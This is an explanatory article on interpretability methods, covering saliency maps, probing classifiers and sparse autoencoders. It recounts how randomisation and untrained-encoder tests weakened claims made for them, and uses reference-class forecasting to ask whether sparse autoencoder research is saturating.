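# Saliency maps, probing classifiers and adversarial defences as precedents for the saturation of sparse autoencoder research

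## What saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders do, and what saturation means

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work has come in waves in which one method attracts a large share of the field's effort. Saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its supposed importance, spread from 2013. Probing classifiers, small models that predict a property from another model's internal numbers, followed from 2015. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite those internal numbers as a sum of a few learned directions, drew much of the field from 2023 until early 2025, when negative results led some leading groups to turn to other work. By then, controlled tests had undercut many of the claims for the two older methods. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network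 err, is a fourth case, because researchers have repeatedly proposed defences and then broken them.

Anyone deciding how much more work to put into SAEs can use the older cases as precedents. How well they serve depends on what each method computes and what people claimed about it.

Demand for methods that explain already trained models grew sharply after 2012, when AlexNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, beat its competitors on the ImageNet benchmark by a wide margin. As Bau recounts in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), engineers then saw that they could make large gains by accepting models whose internal variables nobody had designed to be readable.

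### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a non-linear rule. A common rule is ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

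A gradient is a list of slopes showing how fast one number would change if each of several others were increased slightly on its own. During training, a computer uses back-propagation to calculate the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. With the weights held fixed, back-propagation can also calculate the gradient of an output with respect to the input, which is the starting point for saliency maps.

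### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a classifier simple enough to read directly. If the score for "dog" is just a weighted sum of pixel values, then the size of a pixel's weight is that pixel's importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the gradient of the class score:

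$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$. The method takes a trained network, an image and a class, and produces a map the same size as the image. The brightness of each pixel in the map is the absolute value of $w$ at that pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The computation takes a single backward pass and needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

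Simonyan and his co-authors claimed that these maps rank pixels by their influence on the network's score. They also expected the highlighted pixels to coincide with the object in the photograph, and they tested this by converting maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations. This is fair evidence that the maps often highlight the object, but much weaker evidence that they rank pixels by influence, because a map can outline a dog without revealing much about how the network recognises dogs.

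Raw gradients can also jump when the input changes slightly. Later techniques such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients therefore average many gradients, as Bereska and Gavves explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field. These techniques still produce a score for each part of the input.

### Probing classifiers

A saliency map concerns one input and one output. With a probe, a researcher examines the layers in between. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe for layer $k$ is a linear classifier on that layer's activation vector $h_k$:

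$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only the probe's weights, $W$ and $b$, and not the original network. The probe learns from labelled activations to predict the label, and researchers usually report its accuracy on examples it has not seen. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time and a probe on the last block 31% of the time, with the error rate falling almost without interruption in between.

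Some probes predict the same classes as the network itself, but researchers on language mostly chose labels the network was not trained on. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the network's activations. Researchers took high accuracy as evidence about the network but disagreed on what it showed. Belinkov found that they variously interpreted it as a measure of the representation's quality or of how readable or extractable the information was, often without defining these terms, and sometimes as evidence of how the network does its own task. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) states the strong form of the assumption, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property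 from its activations. This claim goes well beyond the measurement, because a successful probe shows that a classifier can learn to predict the labels from the activations, but not whether the network uses the information.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers hoped SAEs would find the relevant properties without labels, and turned to them because individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and when a model has many of them, listing what each neuron does is of little help in understanding it.

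One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. One had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where a feature is absent four times out of five, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, but rare features seldom occur together, and ReLU filters out small amounts of interference.

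Real networks have far more room for this, because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space of $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be at exact right angles. Elhage and his colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models.

If superposition does occur in language models, the features should be directions in activation space, many more of them than neurons, with only a few active at once. An SAE is a small network that searches for such directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of coefficients $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

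$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ make up the dictionary. Each entry, with its direction $f_i$ and its activation $c_i$, is a latent. (Many papers say "feature" for this too, which blurs the difference between what an SAE produces and what it is meant to discover.) With 512-dimensional activations and a dictionary twice as large, there are 1,024 latents. Training minimises

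$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for fewer active latents. Without a penalty of this kind, an oversized dictionary can rebuild the same vector in many different ways. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of each direction, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by using long directions and tiny activations.

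They had a language model read passages on which a latent was active and write a description of the latent. The model then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. On average their latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. They concluded from this and from experiments on one small grammatical task that a scalable method without labels could resolve superposition in language models.

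Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic worked at the same time on a one-layer model, training on 8 billion activation vectors to split 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. They wrote that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably, or show that it was using a given property to produce an answer. They had also searched for some time for a measure of success as simple as the error on held-out data, but reported finding no satisfactory one. The training loss cannot be that measure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) that it rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which do not guarantee that the latents match any real structure. Experimenters can check latents against the true dictionary on synthetic data, but nobody has the true dictionary for a language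 model.

### The waves in order

Most of the dates below come from Belinkov's review and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the communities that study language models.

| Date | Wave | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Adversarial examples | Early papers on fooling neural networks |
| December 2013 | Saliency | Gradient maps for image classifiers |
| 2015 | Probing | First studies, on word embeddings |
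| 2015–2017 | Saliency | Many new variants |
| 2016 | Probing | Probes for sentence encoders, translation systems and image classifiers |
| 2016–2020 | Saliency | A growing run of sceptical papers |
| 2018–2019 | Probing | Comparisons with randomised networks, then control tasks |
| September 2022 | SAEs | Toy models of superposition |
| September–October 2023 | SAEs | First SAE papers on language models to draw wide attention |
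| May 2024 | SAEs | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model |
| February 2025 | SAEs | Critical comparison with ordinary probes |

For both saliency and probing, the first sceptical papers appeared about three years after the opening ones. For SAEs the gap was at most seventeen months. But the field had grown a great deal by then, so the shorter gap may not have contained fewer papers.

### Saturation

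A line of research is saturated when further work of the same kind yields little new knowledge or use for the resources it takes. Researchers may have learned a great deal from a method and have little left to learn from it. The definition covers only work of the same kind, so probing one more grammatical property in one more model might add nothing while a new way of using probes could still be useful.

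A refuted claim is different from saturation, though the two are easily confused. Belinkov accepts that probes can reveal correlations between activations and linguistic properties, but objects to inferring from them that the network uses those properties. Even when such an inference fails, researchers can still learn new facts from probing. A method can also stop producing new findings while every claim made for it still holds. Refutation usually leads to deflation, meaning that researchers claim less for a method, but they may keep working on it.

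A method can be overtaken by a better one before or after it saturates. The saliency entry in the 2013 localisation contest had an error of 46.4%, beating the same group's 2012 entry, which used an older type of image model and had an error of 50.0%. The group had good reason to drop the older system whether or not another year's work would have improved it. In January 2025, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, made a similar claim about SAEs. A transcoder imitates what a component of the network does to its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds a single set of activations. If the paper is right, SAEs are the worse of the two methods, but that is weak evidence about how much more they could yield.

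Fashion is another reason research attention moves. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the excitement over the geometry of word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, as short-lived, yet current methods for steering language models still use the idea of adding and subtracting meanings. Attention can also move because researchers' questions change. Davies and Khakzar observe that "interpretation" mostly meant saliency until large pre-trained models arrived, after which researchers cared more about what a model had learned in general than about why it gave one particular output. A drop in saliency papers after that point is therefore poor evidence that saliency research had stopped producing useful results.

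The steady flow of papers shows that work on SAEs continues, but not whether that work is still worth the effort, so it cannot rule out saturation. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 SAE studies in October 2026. Other papers that year proposed new training schemes, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), and new accounts of what latents do, as in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026).

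### Reference-class forecasting

Someone dividing money or researchers among methods needs to forecast the returns. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) thought people making forecasts relied far too much on singular information, which concerns the case at hand (here, the method itself), and too little on distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. A planner who looks only at the case at hand tends to be too optimistic. For example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from similar cases an external approach. Later writers call it the "outside view", or reference-class forecasting, after the set of past cases used as a guide.

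In *The outside view*, Collins retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a textbook, and he asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Moments earlier, he had given an estimate in line with those of his more hopeful colleagues. The book took eight years and nobody ever used it.

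The 1977 procedure has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes before, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly. With $m$ for the class average, $s$ for the intuitive estimate and $r$ for predictability on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is

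$$m + r(s - m)$$

Suppose, for illustration, past waves were worth the effort for four years on average, a specialist expects the current one to be worth it for twelve, and $r$ is 0.25. The forecast is then six years.

Kahneman and Tversky noted that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can hide the relevance of other cases. This matters for research planning because the people who know most about a method have usually spent years on it. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested comparing unlike projects by forecasting a ratio instead of an amount. Development projects in different technologies differ widely in cost, but their percentage overruns are comparable. By analogy, one might ask what share of the early claims for a method survived its first controlled tests.

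Choosing the reference class is the hard part, because a broader class supplies more cases but they resemble the new one less. *Reference class forecasting: an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (Conversable Economist blog, 2023) reports Kahneman's advice to try several classes and think harder if they disagree. Transport planners, who adopted the method early, are well placed to do that. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, which covers a tram line in Edinburgh, draws on cost data from 70 years of projects. There is no comparable data on research waves, and anyone who picks three or four of them as precedents already knows how they ended. Even with good data, Kahneman and Tversky promised only that the method would give some protection against completely unrealistic predictions.

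## Saliency maps tested on randomised networks

The gradient maps of 2013 were noisy, with bright pixels scattered over and around the object. Over the next four years researchers found several ways to get cleaner maps from the same trained network. They could rarely tell whether a cleaner map was also a better explanation, because nobody knows what the correct map for a deep network looks like. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal had often guided the design of new methods. They ran a null test, which applies a method where there is nothing to find. They destroyed what a network had learned and measured whether its maps changed. Researchers later applied similar tests to SAEs.

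### How the pictures became cleaner

In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient travels backwards through a ReLU. Ordinary back-propagation blocks the signal at every unit that was inactive for the image in question. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

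Here $f^{l}$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting maps show sharp outlines on a clean background.

Grad-CAM, from 2016, starts from the last convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid recording where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. This produces a coarse patch of colour over the image. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the result by a guided backpropagation map.

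A third group of methods multiplies gradients by the image. Gradient times input does this pixel by pixel. Integrated gradients, from 2017, first averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, typically a black image, to the image $x$:

$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. SmoothGrad, also from 2017, averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

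In 2016 and 2017 three groups, including the inventors of Grad-CAM, noticed that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain. Nie, Zhang and Patel confirmed this on 10,000 ImageNet images in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). Adebayo and his colleagues raised a further doubt by running an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained network, on the same photographs. Its output looked strikingly like a guided backpropagation map.

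### Randomising weights and labels

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues removed it in two ways.

The first test replaces learned weights with random ones. The cascading version randomises the layers one after another, starting at the output layer, and recomputes the map after each step until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. The layer-by-layer version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

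For the second test, the experimenters shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on its training images. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The experimenters then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. As an example, they imagined assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a network trained on these diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

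Besides Inception v3, they used a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing). They compared maps with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with the sign of each score kept
- the same correlation on absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class
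- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each map

To find out what a low score looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | Weights randomised from the output down | Trained on shuffled labels |
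|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Some change, but the digit stays highlighted |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object's shape remains | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |

Gradients and Grad-CAM therefore passed, and guided backpropagation failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which has a guided backpropagation map as one of its factors, failed too. Guided backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and for the same network with completely random weights.

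Part of this result came from a programming error. A referee for NIPS, which accepted the paper and published its reviews (NIPS, 2018), noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps, and asked whether the implementation was correct. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug had kept both kinds of map unchanged even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the guided backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layer at all. The corrected finding is narrower but still damaging, because the last layer determines which class the network chooses.

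Randomising a network's weights takes a few lines of code, and researchers had often done it for other purposes. They could have run the first test as soon as guided backpropagation appeared, four years earlier.

### Why input times gradient still traces the digit

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result, and a linear model shows why. Its output is $w \cdot x$, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The gradient is $w$, so random weights give a map of random noise. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give $x \odot w$, which is zero wherever the image is black, whatever the weights are.

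Take one row of eight pixels crossing the stroke of a digit, with two sets of weights chosen for illustration:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights $w$ | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weights $w'$ | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| $x \odot w$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
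| $x \odot w'$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models have nothing in common, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of their gradients is 0.02. The correlation between the absolute values of their input-times-gradient maps is 0.96, because both maps are blank everywhere except at the stroke. It falls to 0.14 when the signs are kept. Anyone looking at either input-times-gradient map would see the digit and might conclude that the model had detected it.

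The effect is strongest when much of the image is exactly zero. A NIPS referee argued that the real fault is giving zero a special role. In MNIST, zero means that there is no ink, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the model's parameters. It also found that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text.

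Convolution can make a saliency map resemble the image even when the gradient is not multiplied by the input. Adebayo and his colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLU units are active. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so the gradient changes only near edges. The researchers took this as a reason to distrust maps that show edges. The same referee disagreed, arguing that such a network is largely an edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly.

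### Why guided backpropagation ignores later layers

Five months before Adebayo and his colleagues released their results, Nie and colleagues had shown mathematically that guided backpropagation approximately redraws its input. Their simplest case is a network with random weights, in which $N$ filters $w_i$ examine each patch $y$ of the image. A ReLU follows, and then a layer of output weights $V_i$. The plain gradient at the patch is the sum of $V_i w_i$ over the filters that the patch activates. The output weights are as often negative as positive, so the terms tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones. If all the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then for large $N$

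$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i,0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

A filter is active only if its dot product with the patch is positive. Averaging many active filters cancels their components perpendicular to the patch and leaves the patch's direction. Together the patches reproduce the image, and the result does not depend on the class.

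Small filters matter here because larger patches need more filters for an accurate copy. For patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours, Nie and his colleagues put the upper bound on the number needed to keep the error below 0.1 at around a thousand. When every unit was connected to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

Trained weights are not random, so the argument for real networks relies on approximations and experiments. The early filters of a trained network respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map becomes an outline of the object. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, Nie and his colleagues replaced the trained dense layers at the top with random ones, and the map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map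 changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in methods that pass back only positive contributions. One is a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn. In these methods, passing a signal back through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, multiplying by many such matrices in a row turns every starting vector towards the same direction.

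A two-by-two example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

One class starts with the signal $(1,0)$ and another with $(0,1)$. After one layer the signals are $(0.667, 0.333)$ and $(0.333, 0.667)$. After five they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, which would look the same in a picture. In a deep network, the last layer can therefore do little more than rescale the map. When Sixt and his colleagues used LRP to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph, the two maps were almost identical.

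Of the methods in their study that alter the backward pass in this way, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when they removed this interaction, its signals converged too. They suggested that few people had noticed the failure because standard test images contain a single object, so a map has no second object to highlight by mistake, and because users could blame the network for a strange map.

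*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) attributes both failures to a single process. Each method filters out backward signals that oppose the current activations, so at every layer the signal becomes more aligned with the activations, and eventually with the image. This happens even when the weights are random. When Zheng, Sang and Xu deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content, so the methods do respond to some changes in those layers. One of the theorems assumes that the weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, which holds less well in trained networks.

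Zheng and colleagues, who still work on the method, defend the maps for a different purpose and make a weaker claim than the original. They say a guided backpropagation map shows what information from the image the network used, but that its values are not scores of importance.

### Disputes over what failure means

Adebayo and his colleagues emphasised comparisons that ignored the sign of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes the cascading test if the signs are kept. The original experiments support this, since the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. However, anyone who looks at an unsigned picture, as many users do, can still be misled.

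Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images in the randomisation tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network highlights that digit, and a good map for a random network might well do the same, so similar maps need not mean that the method ignores the network. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses.

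They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object each time, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. It performed as well as the plain gradient.

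These results rest mainly on example pictures, but they refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They are compatible with the narrower claim. A network trained to find espresso cups has different early filters from a random one, and Nie and colleagues had already shown that trained early filters shape the map. Guided backpropagation does not show how the later layers use the features the early layers detect.

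Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the use of the test to rank methods. They began by noting that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly when weights are randomised, but clearly outperform plain gradients in tests that blur the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the network. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

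The first is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two unrelated noisy maps the covariance is about zero, and so is the score, which the test counts as an ideal result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good showing may come from noise and not from any sensitivity to what the network has learned.

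Their second argument is that randomising a network from the top down should leave some of the map unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers built on them cannot either, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Their theorem shows that if one of two equal-sized groups of units has activations at least ten times as large as the other's, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

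Binder and his colleagues accept that if a change to the network's parameters changes its predictions, the explanation should change too. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation changes a map at all, without treating a larger change as a better score.

Therefore, if a map fails the test and the experimenter has ruled out a poor choice of task or similarity measure, the map does not differ enough between the trained network and a damaged one to be of use for finding faults in what the network learned. A pass is much weaker evidence. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and printed the resulting noise as a map would pass both of the original tests with near-perfect scores but explain nothing. A NIPS referee similarly wrote in 2018 that the tests could identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

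Researchers can also alter a method until it passes the randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered gradient times input and LRP by making the classes compete for each pixel and setting to zero the pixels that the chosen class did not win. Passing the test cannot establish that this change improved the maps, though it may have.

### Revised tests and their use in 2025 and 2026

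Later versions of the test address some of these faults. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) introduced two versions. The first averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of random variation in the maps. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing maps, on the reasoning that an explanation of a network that has learned nothing should have less structure. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied the second version to classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

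Randomisation has since become one routine check among many. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among more than thirty metrics. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used it to check methods on vision models of different sizes, randomising ten layers at a time. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues, used it only as a complementary diagnostic, but still found that one variant of LRP failed clearly. The maps it produced before and after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00.

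The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the verdict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports several measures for the same maps, before and after complete randomisation of an image classifier:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of image patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
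| RISE, which covers parts of the image at random | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE's maps for the trained and randomised networks have a rank correlation near zero, and their overlap is about 0.10, the level expected by chance. Their cosine similarity is high enough to suggest that RISE ignores the network entirely, but smooth maps with similar values everywhere have a high cosine similarity even when their highest-ranked patches differ.

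*GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models that forecast weather, adds two comparisons that the 2018 tests lacked. The first compares the maps of differently randomised networks with each other, to show how much similarity to expect from the architecture and input alone. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the random models' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's map. The second compares each map with the input, to check for the kind of tracing seen in the digit example. The spatial patterns of the maps and inputs had almost nothing in common.

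Even a method that passes these stricter comparisons may not help in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, treats the two original checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for a downstream task (a practical task that can be described without mentioning interpretability).

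## Probing classifiers tested on random labels

Researchers who study language began running null tests on probing classifiers in 2018, the same year as the saliency tests. Probes posed an extra difficulty because they are themselves trained models, whereas saliency methods only do arithmetic on a trained network. If a probe predicts a property well, the network may have made that property easy to read, or the probe may have learned the task from the labels it was trained on.

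### From a successful probe to a claim about the model

In 2016, the same year that Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, two groups working on language independently introduced linear probes. Language suited the method because linguists had already labelled large collections of text. The usual choice was the Penn Treebank, which has tens of thousands of newspaper sentences, each with a grammatical analysis and one of 45 part-of-speech tags for every word.

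*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presents ten probing tasks for encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector. In these tasks, a classifier uses the vector to predict properties of the sentence, such as its number of words, the tense of its main verb, or whether one of its nouns or verbs has been replaced. Conneau and colleagues reasoned that if a classifier can predict tense from the vectors, then "the pre-trained encoder is storing readable tense information".

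Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, made a bolder claim, about whole sentences. In a dependency tree, a link joins each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" and "was" are one link apart, although five words stand between them. The structural probe learns a single matrix $B$ that should make distances between word vectors match distances in the tree, for every pair of words in every sentence:

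$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_T(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's vector for word $w_i$, and $d_T$ is the distance in the tree. Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words of a sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted distance. They then counted how many links were correct, ignoring direction.

Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to ELMo and BERT, two networks trained to predict words in running text. It recovered 77.0% of the links from ELMo's first layer and 82.5% from one layer of the larger BERT. Joining each word to the next recovered 48.9%, and the probe recovered 59.8% from a randomly initialised layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that the geometry of these networks implicitly contains entire syntax trees. In a companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural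 Probes*, Hewitt wrote more cautiously that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned something, only whether the model encodes it in a form that the probe can extract.

### Probes on untrained encoders

The 2018 suite had already shown that high probe accuracy doesn't always depend on training the encoder. Conneau and colleagues also probed encoders with random weights, which received trained word vectors but had learned nothing about combining them. A probe on one of these encoders predicted the main verb's tense with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% when the same design was trained to translate English to French. Accuracy at spotting a replaced word was 73.3% without training and 73.2% with it. Training did help on some tasks, raising accuracy on whether the subject is singular or plural from 85.8% to 90.3%.

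Conneau and his colleagues thought that the encoder's architecture must suit sentences well even before training. They also found a simpler reason why a probe for tense might do well. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a plain average of the word vectors, which ignores word order, reached 89.1%. A probe can therefore succeed even if the encoder hasn't identified the main verb.

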